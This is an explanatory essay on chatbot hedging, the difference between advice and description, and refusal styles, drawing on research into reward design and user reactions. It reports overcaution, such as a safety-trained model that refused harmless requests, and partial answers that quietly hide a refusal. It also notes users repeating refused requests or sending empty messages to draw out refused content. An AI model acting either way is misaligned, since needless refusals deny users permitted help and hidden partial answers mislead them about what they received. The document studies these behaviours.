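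The simulated reader also has to interpret phrases as real readers do. Band and colleagues acknowledge that many of their model's statements of confidence were fairly unambiguous, such as percentages, and that looser phrases need more study. Suppose the simulated reader takes "I'm not sure, but I think" to mean 60 per cent, while real users take it to mean 30. The policy would learn to use the phrase for answers with about a 60 per cent chance of being right, and users would dismiss many answers they should take seriously. Averaging people's ratings of a phrase doesn't fully solve this, because people can disagree widely about what it means.

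Misplaced hedges can reduce acceptance of correct contributions. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) compares two ways of choosing which of an AI partner's contributions to hedge. When only mistakes were hedged, acceptance of those mistakes fell from 59 to 34 per cent, and acceptance of correct contributions didn't change significantly. When a detector chose what to hedge, 69 per cent of the contributions it flagged were mistakes, and acceptance of the correct ones it flagged fell from 87 to 49 per cent.

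Because a reward model scores one response at a time, it can't distinguish a sincere hedge from a habitual one. Some designers try to limit habitual hedging by counting hedging words. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to describe images, allows one to three hedges in a typical caption and cuts the reward by about a tenth for each extra one. This discourages hedging every claim to avoid mistakes, but it also penalises an honest description of a blurred photograph in which five things are unclear.

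When the answers are known, a proper scoring rule can discourage a policy from habitually hedging answers it usually gets right, even though the rule can't identify the habit in any single response. Suppose, as before, that a flat answer is read as 0.9 confidence and a hedged one as 0.6. A policy that hedges answers it gets right 95 per cent of the time has an average loss of 0.17, but would lose only 0.05 by stating them flatly, so over many questions training favours flat answers. A reward model without an answer key can discourage the habit only as far as it can judge which answers are correct.

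Developers can also test sincerity by asking the model the same question many times. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) treats a model as confident in a claim if its repeated answers rarely contradict it, then checks whether the wording matches. On this measure, 0.5 means hedging has no relation to confidence, and leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) also uses repeated answers for training, adding hedges that match the model's consistency without changing its claims. Neither approach needs an answer key, but a model can repeat the same mistake every time. Stating that mistake without a hedge would count as sincere but would still mislead a user who relied on it.

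## Advice and description

A developer can score the answer "I think it's Canberra" because the capital of Australia is a known fact. The advice "Don't take ibuprofen while you're on lisinopril" is harder to score, because a user could know everything about both drugs and still wonder whether to follow it. The statement "Ibuprofen can weaken lisinopril's effect on your blood pressure" only describes what the drugs do. A chatbot can often answer a question with either advice or a description, and the choice depends partly on what advising is.

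### Three accounts of advising

Philosophers have usually treated advice as either a directive, like a command, or a kind of assertion. Habgood-Coote (2024) reviews and rejects both views in *Thinking Together*. On the directive account, an adviser tries to get the hearer to do something, but her authority comes from knowing what is good for him rather than from rank. The best evidence for this account is that people advise in bare imperatives, such as "Water your seedlings after you plant them!" On the assertive account, she tells him something that bears on his decision, often what would be best for him. This account fits advice such as "You ought to water your seedlings" and "Watering your seedlings helps them to root."

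Searle's view of advice changed over time. In *Speech Acts* he denied that advising is a kind of requesting and called it "more like telling you what is best for you". By 1979 he distinguished advising someone *to* do something from advising someone *that* something is so, and in 1985 he and Daniel Vanderveken classed advising as a directive.

Habgood-Coote thinks that neither account covers everything people call advising. "Laura advised Robin to take up running" reports a recommendation, while "Ruth advised Mark that there were frogs on the cycle path" reports an assertion. People can also advise by asking questions. In one example, Fred is thinking of leaving his home town while his partner stays behind. His friend Alex asks what his partner thinks and whether he has considered different ways to handle a long-distance relationship, but she recommends nothing and states no relevant facts.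 Habgood-Coote argues that she has still advised him, since she deserves part of the credit if he decides well.

Habgood-Coote argues that many such facts and questions are not indirect recommendations, although a defender of the directive account could say that they all are. For example, someone considering a change of career who hears "The job market is tough everywhere" learns something relevant without being told whether to change. A defender of the assertive account could claim, with equal support, that every recommendation is an indirect assertion, so appealing to indirect speech acts favours neither account.

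His own proposal is that advising is a kind of shared thinking, which people carry out through several kinds of speech act. The two people treat a problem as if it belonged to both of them, but only the advisee's reasons count, and the advisee makes the decision. If Tariq asks Hannah how to train for a marathon and she writes him a plan, she has advised him. If she then starts phoning him every morning to wake him up and booking his physiotherapy, she has moved from advising to joint planning, and he could fairly tell her to stop.

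Hinchman (2005), in *Advising as Inviting to Trust*, allows that advising is sometimes just giving someone useful information or encouraging him to act on a reason he already has. But an adviser can also invite the hearer to trust her. If he reasonably accepts, her advice itself gives him a reason to act. For example, a customer who reasonably trusts a pharmacist has a reason to avoid ibuprofen as soon as she says "Don't take it", even before she explains the risk to his blood pressure.

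Habgood-Coote disagrees. He holds that advice rests on reasons the hearer already has, and that it doesn't require deference, because equals can advise each other. The pharmacist example fits his view if her words are simply good evidence of a danger that existed before she spoke. That reading also suits chatbots better, because a user can ask how reliable a chatbot's recommendations are without deciding whether a machine can invite trust.

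### What a recommendation needs beyond the facts

A simple calculation shows how much more a chatbot needs to know to advise than to describe. Let *p* be the chance that ibuprofen raises a user's blood pressure enough to matter, *L* how bad that would be for her, and *B* how much she would gain from the pain relief. Leaving other risks aside, she should avoid ibuprofen if

pL > B

Suppose *p* is 0.1 and *B* is 1. If a rise in blood pressure would be 5 times as bad for a user as the relief is good, the expected loss is 0.5 and she should take the drug. If it would be 20 times as bad for another user, the expected loss is 2 and she should not. A chatbot can tell both users the same *p* without knowing anything about them. To recommend whether to take the drug, it also needs rough estimates of *L*, which depends on the user's health, and of *B*, which depends on how much the pain bothers her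 and whether another painkiller would work.

Habgood-Coote points out that advice appeals to the hearer's own desires, goals or existing commitments, as in "Given that you're trying to get fit, take up running!" An adviser may try to change what the hearer cares about, but if she fails, she may have to advise him based on goals she doesn't share. An instruction that serves only the speaker's goals isn't advice. If a company makes its chatbot discourage every combination of medicines purely to avoid lawsuits, the chatbot's "Don't take ibuprofen" has the form of advice but lacks the kind of reason that advice requires.

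Advisers are also answerable for their recommendations. Habgood-Coote imagines a parent telling a teenager going to a party, "Be home by 10:30!" and "Don't drink more than two beers!" The curfew is an order under the rules of the house, and the parent can insist on it even if everyone agrees that it isn't for the best. The remark about beer is advice. The teenager can ask what would be so bad about a third, and if he wins the argument, the parent has to take the advice back.

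A user can ask a chatbot the same kind of question, such as whether to take ibuprofen with lisinopril. Someone who says that ibuprofen weakens lisinopril's effect has to defend that fact, while someone who says "Don't take it" must also defend the claim that the fact is a good enough reason for this user to avoid ibuprofen. The recommendation can therefore be bad even if every fact behind it is correct. The user is still responsible for what she does.

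### When a description works as advice

The same sentence can be advice in one conversation and description in another. Suppose a user writes, "My back is killing me. Should I take ibuprofen with my lisinopril?" If the chatbot replies, "Ibuprofen can weaken lisinopril's effect", she will reasonably read this as advice against taking ibuprofen. If a pharmacy student asks which common painkillers interact with lisinopril, the same reply could simply describe an interaction.

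The hearer may also miss the recommendation. Habgood-Coote notes that Mark may not realise he should avoid the cycle path if he doesn't know that the frogs on it belong to an endangered species. Similarly, a user who doesn't know what lisinopril is for may not see why a weaker effect matters.

If a speaker can withdraw a recommendation without contradicting her sentence, the recommendation came from the context. Habgood-Coote uses pairs of sentences that suggest this test. A speaker can sensibly advise someone that a train leaves in ten minutes and add that she wouldn't catch it herself, but she can't sensibly advise him to catch that train and add that in his place she wouldn't. Similarly, a pharmacist could sensibly say, "Ibuprofen can weaken lisinopril's effect, but in your place I'd take it for a day or two," but not, "Don't take ibuprofen, but in your place I'd take it."

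The choice between advice and description affects accountability. A company whose chatbot wrote "Don't take ibuprofen" has recommended something. If the chatbot gave only the fact behind that advice, the company could claim that it recommended nothing, even though the user had asked what to do and acted on the obvious implication.

### How annotators can separate them

To train a reward model to treat the two acts differently, developers need a way to label them. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (Tannenbaum, 2026) gives usable definitions for shopping questions. A response counts as a recommendation if it proposes options, names places to buy, or prefers one option under some condition, even if it doesn't urge the user to buy. If the user names two hotels and the response compares them without preferring either, it is a balanced description. A response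 counts as steering the user away from a hotel only if it directs her to an alternative because the hotel doesn't meet a need she has stated. Listing the hotel's drawbacks isn't enough.

Under these definitions, the same two hotel names can be a recommendation if the chatbot chose them and part of a description if the user did. An annotator therefore has to read the user's message as well as the response.

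Of the 67 shopping conversations in Tannenbaum's data, 52 included a recommendation and 14 included only comparisons, facts or other neutral material. The remaining one presented unattributed customer testimonials without directly recommending anything. These counts are weak evidence about chatbots in general. A single AI assistant labelled the conversations without independent human coders, the sample was mostly about hotels and travel, and Tannenbaum founded a company that helps brands become more visible in AI responses.

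Human coders have trouble with the same boundary. In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) collected 35,055 responses to mental-health questions from 41 models. Eight members of the study team labelled a sample by whether each response recommended a named treatment, advised against it, did both for different uses, or mentioned it neutrally. Agreement was measured on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. In the final test, coders reached 0.84 on whether a response advised against a treatment, but only 0.61 on the choice among all four labels.

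In an earlier round, nearly all the disagreement was over the labels "neutral" and "recommended". Flathers and colleagues then clarified the instructions. A response recommends a treatment if it presents the treatment as a real option for later, advises against it if it gives reasons against the treatment for this person, and is neutral if it only describes the treatment without leaning either way. Even so, of the 2,509 items whose label both coders agreed on in the final test, 2,171 were recommendations and only 28 were neutral.

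The researchers counted neutral mentions as recommendations in their main results, because a user who has asked for options may assume the chatbot endorses any treatment it names. That is sensible for studying what users might do, but it would be a poor way to train a reward model to tell description from advice, because it removes that distinction.

### What recommendations do to people

*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) tested whether advice needs supporting reasons to influence people. In an online experiment in May 2023, participants read advice for or against sacrificing one life to save five. The advice came with or without a supporting argument and was attributed either to ChatGPT or to a "moral advisor". Participants then judged whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from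 killing five others. The analysis included the 1,269 people who correctly recalled both the source and the advice.

| Source and form of the advice | Judged pushing right after advice in favour | Judged pushing right after advice against |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, without argument | 77% | 23% |
| Moral advisor, with argument | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor, without argument | 78% | 19% |

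The direction of the advice made a difference of 43 to 59 percentage points. Removing the argument made no statistically significant difference in any of the four comparisons. Krügel and colleagues suggest that moral dilemmas are distressing and that people welcome any advice that gets them out of one. The result may therefore not apply to questions about painkillers. The choice was also hypothetical, and the advice came from answers ChatGPT gave in December 2022. By the time Krügel and colleagues wrote the paper, ChatGPT recognised the dilemma and no longer took a side.

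People had much more at stake in an experiment with real money. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The final sample of 572 included the people who acted as human advisers.

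Participants rated ChatGPT as much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. ChatGPT was also more likely to share facts about the charity and explain its recommendations, and it suggested an amount to donate in 64 per cent of conversations, compared with 33 per cent for human advisers. Yet average donations were £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

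The two experiments are compatible. Krügel and colleagues decided which way each piece of advice would point, while the advisers in the donation study could say what they liked. ChatGPT affirmed the person's plan in 87 per cent of conversations, compared with 47 per cent for human advisers. When the researchers asked it directly for a decision, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times, but the amounts it suggested in conversation averaged £36.70. Advice that mostly agrees with people's plans will not change average donations much, and advice that raises some donations and lowers others could also leave the average unchanged.

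Neither study had a group that received the relevant facts without a recommendation. Krügel and colleagues show that a recommendation given without reasons can sway people, but we can't tell from their experiment whether the reasons alone would have swayed them as much. A developer would need that comparison to know what changes when a chatbot turns advice into description.

### Disclaimers, referrals and providers' rules

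Chatbots can also qualify medical advice by adding a disclaimer or referring the user to a professional. A disclaimer such as "I'm not a doctor" is a statement about the speaker's qualifications, while a referral such as "Talk to your doctor" is a second piece of advice. Neither cancels a recommendation in the same response, but a chatbot that gives only a referral is declining to answer.

Disclaimers seem to have become rare in newer models. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 medical questions to 17 language models three times each in early 2025. Disclaimers appeared in 26.3 per cent of answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model released in 2022. The average fell to 12.4 per cent for models from 2023, 7.5 per cent for those from 2024 and 0.97 per cent for those from 2025. The lisinopril question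 would probably never have got a disclaimer, since even GPT-3.5 Turbo added one to only 0.3 per cent of its answers about medication safety and drug interactions.

In the 2026 mental-health audit, 11 per cent of responses had a disclaimer and 85 per cent recommended consulting a professional. It would be a mistake to read the 11 per cent as a recovery from 0.97, for several reasons:

- **Questions:** All of the audit's questions were about mental health, compared with a fifth of Sharma and colleagues' questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo's disclaimer rate in their study was 80.7 per cent on mental health, far above its rate on any other subject.
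- **Models:** The 2025 figure averages four models and the audit covers 41, which vary enormously. Twenty-one of them used disclaimers in under 2 per cent of responses, while Qwen 3.5 Plus used them in about nine out of ten.
- **Method:** Sharma and colleagues searched for set phrases and checked them by hand. Flathers and colleagues had another language model judge the responses.

GPT-3.5 Turbo's results in both studies show how much these choices matter. In the audit, its disclaimer rate ranged from 4 to 24 per cent, depending on whether the question came from a clinician, a carer or a patient. The 85 per cent figure is even further from Sharma and colleagues' measure, because they deliberately excluded suggestions to consult a physician. The figure is also less certain than the number of responses suggests, because on a test sample the judging model found such a recommendation in 85 per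 cent of responses, while human coders found one in 74 per cent.

When a patient or carer asked the question, 95 per cent of responses recommended seeing a professional. Such a common referral can't help a user tell which problems need a doctor, just as hedging every answer can't help her tell which answers to check. The referral can still be useful as a next step.

Flathers and colleagues note that model developers restrict medical advice in their usage policies and remind users not to rely on the products for medical decisions. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025, for example, prohibited tailored advice that requires a licence, such as medical or legal advice, unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved. A rule like this still allows general information. In the earlier calculation, the general information is *p*, and the chatbot begins to tailor its advice when it fills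 in *L* and *B* for a particular user.

By default, the models don't follow that line closely. In the audit, responses to open questions such as "What would you recommend for me?" recommended an average of 11.8 treatments or other resources. Flathers and colleagues used the developers' programming interfaces without adding instructions, so consumer products may behave differently.

### Whether a reward should favour description

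The case for turning advice into description is strongest when the answer depends on what the user values. A user with back pain knows how much it hurts and how worried she is about her blood pressure, and the chatbot usually doesn't. Given the facts, she can weigh these concerns herself. Krügel and colleagues' results are another reason for caution, because a recommendation can sway people even when it gives them nothing to evaluate. Habgood-Coote thinks that advice without a recommendation can respect people's independence and help them learn to decide well, particularly in personal matters such as relationships.

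But a user may ask "Should I take it?" because she can't weigh the pros and cons herself. Habgood-Coote describes four kinds of people who seek advice, and only one of them mainly needs facts.

| The user's position | What helps her most |
|---|---|
| The decision is beyond her | A recommendation from someone trustworthy who has her interests at heart |
| She lacks relevant facts | Information about the options and their outcomes |
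| She can decide, but the stakes are high | Someone to think it through with |
| She wants to get better at deciding | Practice, with guidance |

A real user may be in several of these positions at once. A chatbot that gives only facts to someone out of her depth leaves her with the part of the problem she couldn't solve.

Suppose 100 users ask whether to take ibuprofen with lisinopril, and 80 of them would do better to avoid it. If everyone follows the advice "Don't take it", 80 users make the right choice. A description of how the drugs interact is true for all 100, but if only 70 of them draw the right conclusion from it, the advice is better. If 90 do, the description is better. A rater who checks only the facts would favour the description in both cases. Training on such ratings would teach the model to avoid recommendations even when users needed them.

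The mental-health audit contains a possible example of withheld advice. Lisdexamfetamine is the only drug that the US regulator has approved for binge-eating disorder. When asked specifically about medication, models recommended it in 91 per cent of responses to clinicians and 79 per cent of responses to patients. When asked more generally for a recommendation, they recommended it in 92 per cent of responses to clinicians but 18 per cent of responses to patients. Most models evidently had the information but left it out unless the patient asked about medication. Part of the gap may instead arise because the clinicians' messages always named the diagnosis, while the patients' messages often only described symptoms.

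Flathers and colleagues doubt that models should stop recommending treatments altogether, because people can find the same information through a web search. They also consider having models give information to clinicians and referrals to everyone else. That would require the chatbot to know who is asking, and guessing from someone's writing style is unreliable and could be unfair. They favour cautious education for all users, with frequent audits of what the models suggest.

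A chatbot can often avoid the choice by making its recommendation conditional: "If you're elderly, dehydrated or have kidney problems, avoid ibuprofen. Otherwise, paracetamol is generally the safer choice." The user supplies the facts about her health and still gets an answer. The chatbot could also ask about her kidneys before recommending anything, though a rater who sees only that reply may mark it down for not answering.

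Changing advice into description alters both its content and its force, so description invariance gives no reason to score the two equally. Which should score higher depends on the prompt. When the pharmacy student asks which painkillers interact with lisinopril, "Ibuprofen does" is a better answer than "Don't take ibuprofen." When the user with the bad back describes her health and asks what to do, a sound recommendation with its reason should score higher than the fact alone.

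## Refusal, redirection and partial answers

A chatbot can also decline to give either a recommendation or the facts, and it can do so openly or in a way the user may not notice. Suppose the user on lisinopril asks whether she can take ibuprofen and gets one of these responses:

| Response | Does she learn that the chatbot is withholding help? | Does she learn why? | Does she learn where else to go? |
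|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't help with questions about combining medicines." | Yes | No | No |
| "I'm not allowed to advise on combining medicines, but a pharmacist can." | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Please ask a pharmacist whether you can take ibuprofen with lisinopril." | Only by inference | No | Yes |
| "Some painkillers don't mix well with blood-pressure medicines, so it's wise to be careful." | No | No | No |

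The last response is a partial answer. It is true, but she could easily take it for everything the chatbot has to offer, because listeners normally assume that a speaker is following Grice's maxims and has told them as much as they need. Nothing in the partial answer cancels that assumption the way an open refusal would.

The open refusal also commits the chatbot to not answering, whereas the partial answer only makes a general claim and adds a little advice. If the user doesn't realise that the chatbot is refusing, there is no uptake in Austin's sense, and to her the response is just a poor answer.

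### How chatbots refuse

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, classify refusals with ideas from pragmatics, the study of how people use language in context. Their scheme has three layers:

- **Action:** whether the response delivers all, part or none of what the user requested. Only the content counts, so a response that announces a refusal and then gives the information is compliance.
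- **Reason:** whether the chatbot gives no reason, says that it lacks the ability, cites its rules, or objects to the request on ethical grounds.
- **Wording:** whether the refusal is explicit or the user has to infer it, and what comes with it, such as an apology, criticism of the request or an alternative.

The reason for a refusal helps the user decide what to do next. If the chatbot can't look up current prescribing information, she might try one that can. If a company rule prevents it from answering, she can ask somebody the rule doesn't cover. If it objects on ethical grounds, that implies she should stop asking. She can't tell which of these applies from the stock phrase "I can't help with that."

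Li and colleagues sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models and had GPT-5.5 classify the 3,200 responses, after checking its labels against human ones on 100 examples. The models complied fully or partly in 21 per cent of cases and refused in 77 per cent, and a safety filter blocked most of the rest. Of the refusals, 70 per cent gave an ethical reason, 6 per cent cited a rule, 1 per cent cited a lack of ability and 23 per cent gave no reason. Ninety per cent of the refusals were explicit, 55 per cent offered help with something else, and 39 per cent provided some alternative help.

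Models thus usually refuse openly when a request is plainly harmful. The study provides less evidence about borderline questions, where a vague answer is easier to mistake for a full one. Refusals fell to 47 per cent for specialised advice, the category closest to the ibuprofen question, compared with 95 per cent for violent crimes.

Pragmatics also explains why the wording of a refusal can hurt. People try to protect their own and each other's "face", the image they present to others, and a refusal threatens it. They usually soften the threat with apologies, hedges and excuses. Li and colleagues found no hedges in the models' refusals and few prefatory explanations. Apologies appeared in more than 90 per cent of refusals by OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024, but in at most 4 per cent by early 2026. Giving an ethical reason for a refusal also puts the blame on the user. About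 40 per cent of refusals described the request as wrong in some way even when it was about suicide and self-harm.

Words of concern don't always soften a refusal. When a user asked how to paralyse somebody with a knife, Claude Sonnet 3.7 refused and encouraged anyone having thoughts of harming others to see a mental-health professional. Li and colleagues label this as empathy but point out that it also implies that the user is ill. A reward based only on expressions of concern would score this response like one that comforted somebody in distress.

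### Rewarding the parts of a refusal

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024), from OpenAI, presents a method for controlling these details as an alternative to human ratings, which can teach a model the raters' own habits. In one experiment, some raters favoured answering self-harm requests with a US suicide hotline number, which is useless to people in other countries.

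The method sorts requests into those the chatbot should refuse briefly (a hard refusal), those it should decline with care (a soft refusal) and those it should answer. A language model acting as grader then answers yes-or-no questions about each response. The rules' verdict on a feature depends on the kind of request, as this selection shows. A dash means there is no verdict.

| Feature of the response | Hard refusal | Soft refusal | Compliance |
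|---|---|---|---|
| Short apology | Required | – | – |
| Apology that acknowledges the user's feelings | – | Required | – |
| Statement that the chatbot can't comply | Required | Desired | – |
| Judgemental language | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | – |
| Encouragement to seek professional help | Undesired | Required | – |
| Content beyond a brief refusal | Must be absent | – | – |
| Complete answer to the request | Unacceptable | – | Desired |

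To turn these rules into a reward, Mu and colleagues start with an ordinary reward model trained only on helpfulness. For a prompt p and a response c, they add a weighted sum of the features:

R_total(p, c) = R_helpful(p, c) + Σ wᵢφᵢ(p, c)

Each φᵢ is usually the probability the grader assigns to "yes" on one question, and wᵢ is that feature's weight. Some features instead combine several answers into an overall class, such as "ideal".

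Suppose a user requests malware, and the weights are 0.8 for an apology, 1.5 for saying that the chatbot can't comply, −0.6 for added content and −4 for forbidden content. The grader gives each of these a probability of either 0 or 1. "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" scores 0.5 for helpfulness and gains 2.3 from the rules, for a total of 2.8. Adding a suggestion to study network defence raises the helpfulness score to 0.9 but reduces the gain from the rules to 1.7, for a total of 2.6. Working malware scores 2.0 for helpfulness but loses 4 under the rules, for a total of −2.0.

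The order is right, but the brief refusal is only slightly ahead of the one with a suggestion. Mu and colleagues choose the weights by minimising a hinge loss, which for each pair of responses is

max(0, 1 + R_total(worse) − R_total(better))

The loss is zero only when the better response leads by at least 1. Here the lead is 0.2, so the loss is 0.8. Changing the weight for added content from −0.6 to −1.4 would lower the second refusal's total to 1.8 and reduce the loss to zero.

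To get enough pairs, Mu and colleagues had a model write four responses to each prompt. For a request that calls for a hard refusal, these could be an ideal refusal, two flawed ones and one with forbidden content. The researchers labelled only 518 responses by hand, to improve the grader's instructions. They then compared three versions of a large model on requests that their own team had assessed:

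| Training | Responses without unsafe content | Safe requests answered | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The F1 score combines the other two columns and is high only when both are high. The model trained on human safety ratings was the safest, but it refused many harmless requests, including one about how best to steal a base in baseball. An earlier version had refused every harmless request in the evaluation. Mu and colleagues traced this to the comparison data, which contained three times as many examples of good refusals as of bad ones. The reward model had learned to score an unnecessary refusal almost as highly as a helpful answer.

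A rule-based reward can reflect any difference between responses that has its own feature, if the grader detects that feature reliably. The largest grader was right 98 per cent of the time about whether a response said it couldn't comply, but only 83 per cent of the time about whether it answered the request completely. Openness about not complying is therefore relatively easy to reward. Under the rules, it is required in a hard refusal, and desirable but not essential in a soft one. Yes-or-no features are less suited to judging quality, because they can show that a refusal contains extra content but not whether that content would help anybody.

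### Rewarding safe help

OpenAI moved away from hard refusals with GPT-5. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) criticises refusal training for making a model's behaviour depend too much on how a request sounds. Yuan and colleagues asked o3, an earlier OpenAI model, for technical details about igniting a firework compound from a distance. It answered fully when the question read like an engineering exercise, but refused when slightly different wording made the same question sound more suspicious.

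Their alternative, safe-completion training, first teaches the model to choose among three kinds of response:

- **Direct answer**, for harmless requests.
- **Safe completion**, which gives general guidance without practical details, for requests on restricted subjects.
- **Refusal with redirection**, for requests that the model can't safely meet even in part. The model declines politely, briefly explains why and suggests alternatives.

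If a user clearly intends harm, the policy tells the model to refuse even when it could safely give general information.

Reinforcement learning then refines this behaviour with the reward

r = h × s

The score s measures safety from 0 for a serious violation to 1 for full compliance with OpenAI's policy, and h measures helpfulness from 0 to 1. A response can get a high h score directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by offering useful alternatives or giving a transparent, well-reasoned refusal.

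Because the reward multiplies the helpfulness score h by the safety score s, helpfulness can't make up for a serious violation. The reward also favours a partial answer when a complete one would be somewhat unsafe. For example, a detailed answer with h = 0.9 and s = 0.5 gets a reward of 0.45, while a general one with h = 0.6 and s = 1 gets 0.6.

The two OpenAI designs can rank the same refusals in opposite orders. The table uses the malware request again, with the revised weight and invented values for h and s. Only the order within each column matters.

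| Response | Rule-based reward | Safe-completion reward |
|---|---|---|
| Brief apology and refusal | 2.8 | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 |
| The same refusal with a suggestion to study network defence | 1.8 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 |
| Working malware | −2.0 | 1 × 0 = 0 |

In 2024 the suggestion spoiled an ideal hard refusal. Under the 2025 design it is the main way for a refusal to earn reward.

Safe-completion training can measure how useful an alternative is, but it combines every kind of help in a single score. That score credits a transparent refusal as indirect help, and it can credit a partial answer as direct help for meeting some of the request, whether or not the answer tells the user that something is missing. Yuan and colleagues' three kinds of response have the same gap, because only refusal with redirection requires the model to decline openly. In their published example, GPT-5 does first say that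 it can't give detailed instructions, then offers general guidance. The reward allows this openness but doesn't clearly require it.

Yuan and colleagues compared the two kinds of training on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. A controlled comparison used two experimental models that differed only in their safety training, and a second comparison used o3 and GPT-5. A language model graded the helpfulness of each safe response from 1 to 4. In the controlled comparison, safe-completion training improved helpfulness slightly on harmless and ambiguous requests and by more than a point on malicious ones. The gain on malicious requests is partly a result of the scale, on which a hard refusal scores 1, general safety information scores 2, and a partial answer or a concrete alternative scores 3. A model that replaces hard refusals with alternatives therefore scores higher even if no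 user needs the alternatives.

The human evaluation is better evidence. Three to five people compared each pair of responses to 2,000 requests about illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policy. In the controlled comparison, they judged 90 per cent of the safe-completion model's responses safe, compared with 87 per cent of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion response more helpful in 53 per cent of pairs and less helpful in 30 per cent. The remaining unsafe responses also seem to have been less harmful. On prompts about biological risks, an automated grader rated 14.7 per cent of GPT-5's unsafe responses as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7 per cent of o3's.

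Unlike users, these reviewers saw two responses side by side, so they could see from a fuller answer what a vaguer one had left out. Yuan and colleagues didn't measure whether users would notice the omission.

### How users react

People generally dislike short refusals. In an early study, Joel Wester and colleagues (2024) asked about 105 people to rate different styles of denial. According to Li and colleagues' summary, participants often found brief denials more frustrating, and less useful, appropriate and relevant, than responses that gave information or redirected them.

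Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, tested five strategies with 480 people in the United States. Each participant saw eight exchanges with a chatbot and was told the motive behind each request. Somebody asking for classic jokes, for instance, might be collecting them for a light-hearted book or looking for ones to turn against a group of people. GPT-4o had written the responses in advance:

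- **Direct refusal** declined in a few words.
- **Explained refusal** added a reason.
- **Redirection** openly declined and offered related information.
- **Partial compliance** gave general, deliberately vague information and never mentioned declining.
- **Full compliance** answered the request.

Participants rated full compliance highest, followed by partial compliance. Compared with full compliance, a direct refusal lowered ratings of helpfulness, satisfaction, transparency and willingness to use the chatbot again. Partial compliance lowered each of these by less than half as much, and explained refusals and redirections fell between the two. Ratings depended most on how closely the response matched what participants expected, and the user's motive made almost no difference.

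Zheng and colleagues conclude that partial compliance is the best way to refuse, but they also describe it as creating "an illusion of compliance". Participants rated it as more transparent than a direct refusal, although it was the only one of the four refusal strategies designed to hide that the chatbot was refusing. This makes the ratings hard to interpret. They may measure how open a response feels, but they don't measure whether people correctly understood what they had received.

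The experiment also can't show whether people liked partial compliance for its content or for its lack of an explicit refusal. Partial compliance gave a general answer without openly declining, while redirection openly declined and then offered something related. A sixth strategy, which gave the same general answer and added "I've left out the details", would have separated the two explanations.

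Zheng and colleagues then scored the five strategies with five reward models and with GPT-4o as a judge. Partial compliance was often the lowest-scoring refusal strategy. When the prompt stated a malicious motive, several of the models scored direct refusal highest. Two others scored full compliance highest on one set of harmful requests, whatever the motive. Zheng and colleagues see the low scores for partial compliance as a failure to match what users want. A developer who cares about openness might welcome those scores, but the study doesn't show that the reward models penalised concealment rather than vagueness.

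Ratings of a refusal can also depend on the period they cover. Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Single Turn*, surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental-health support and 21 mental-health professionals. Participants read accounts of refusals and rated their psychological impact from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). The average was 3.49 for the first few hours and 4.07, close to neutral, for the longer term. Professionals gave slightly higher ratings than users, at 4.07 against 3.64.

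The groups were small, only 13 of the users had experienced such a refusal, and the long-term ratings were predictions. The accounts also came from news stories and Reddit discussions, where people mostly report bad experiences. Even so, the results give a reason not to judge a refusal only by how the user feels straight afterwards. Tang and colleagues conclude from follow-up interviews with 16 of the participants that a refusal's effects depend on what the user expected, how the chatbot words it, what other help it suggests and what happens next. They recommend telling people about a chatbot's limits before they run into them.

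### Whether users continue the conversation

Ratings in an experiment may not match what people do when they want something from a chatbot. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, studied this behavior in records of real conversations with 15 models. A chatbot may answer a request in one conversation and refuse the same request in another because its output is partly random. For example, Vicuna-13b refused to write a gangster's speech for one user but wrote it for another who had sent an identical request, and only the user who got the speech continued the conversation.

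Kireyev compared many such cases, adjusting for each request's content and risk, and recorded whether the user sent another message after the chatbot's first response. He had enough data for 13 precise estimates, each for one model on one collection of conversations. In seven, a refusal lowered the chance of another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect.

The adjustment matters because people who send risky requests are less likely to continue the conversation, however the chatbot replies. For Koala-13b, users continued 21 percentage points less often after a refusal, but the estimated effect of the refusal itself was only 3 points and not statistically significant. The method still assumes that nothing else relevant differs between the matched conversations. Most of the models date from 2023 and 2024, and the two collections over-represent enthusiasts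 and people testing the systems.

The effect of a refusal also depends on who is asking. A refusal by GPT-4o reduced continuation by 7.6 points in general traffic but by 2.9 in a sample chosen to include more risky requests. Wording may matter too, though Kireyev didn't test this directly. For one version of GPT-4, short refusals reduced continuation by 16.6 points and long ones by 9.6.

GPT-3.5 Turbo had the only sizeable estimated increase, 8.2 points, and it was not statistically significant. Kireyev found that when those users' next messages contained text, 78 per cent repeated or escalated the refused request. Tactics typical of attempts to get round a chatbot's safeguards appeared in 17.3 per cent, compared with 4.6 per cent after the chatbot had complied. Of all follow-ups, 41 per cent were empty messages, which made the chatbot respond again, often with the content it had just refused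 to produce.

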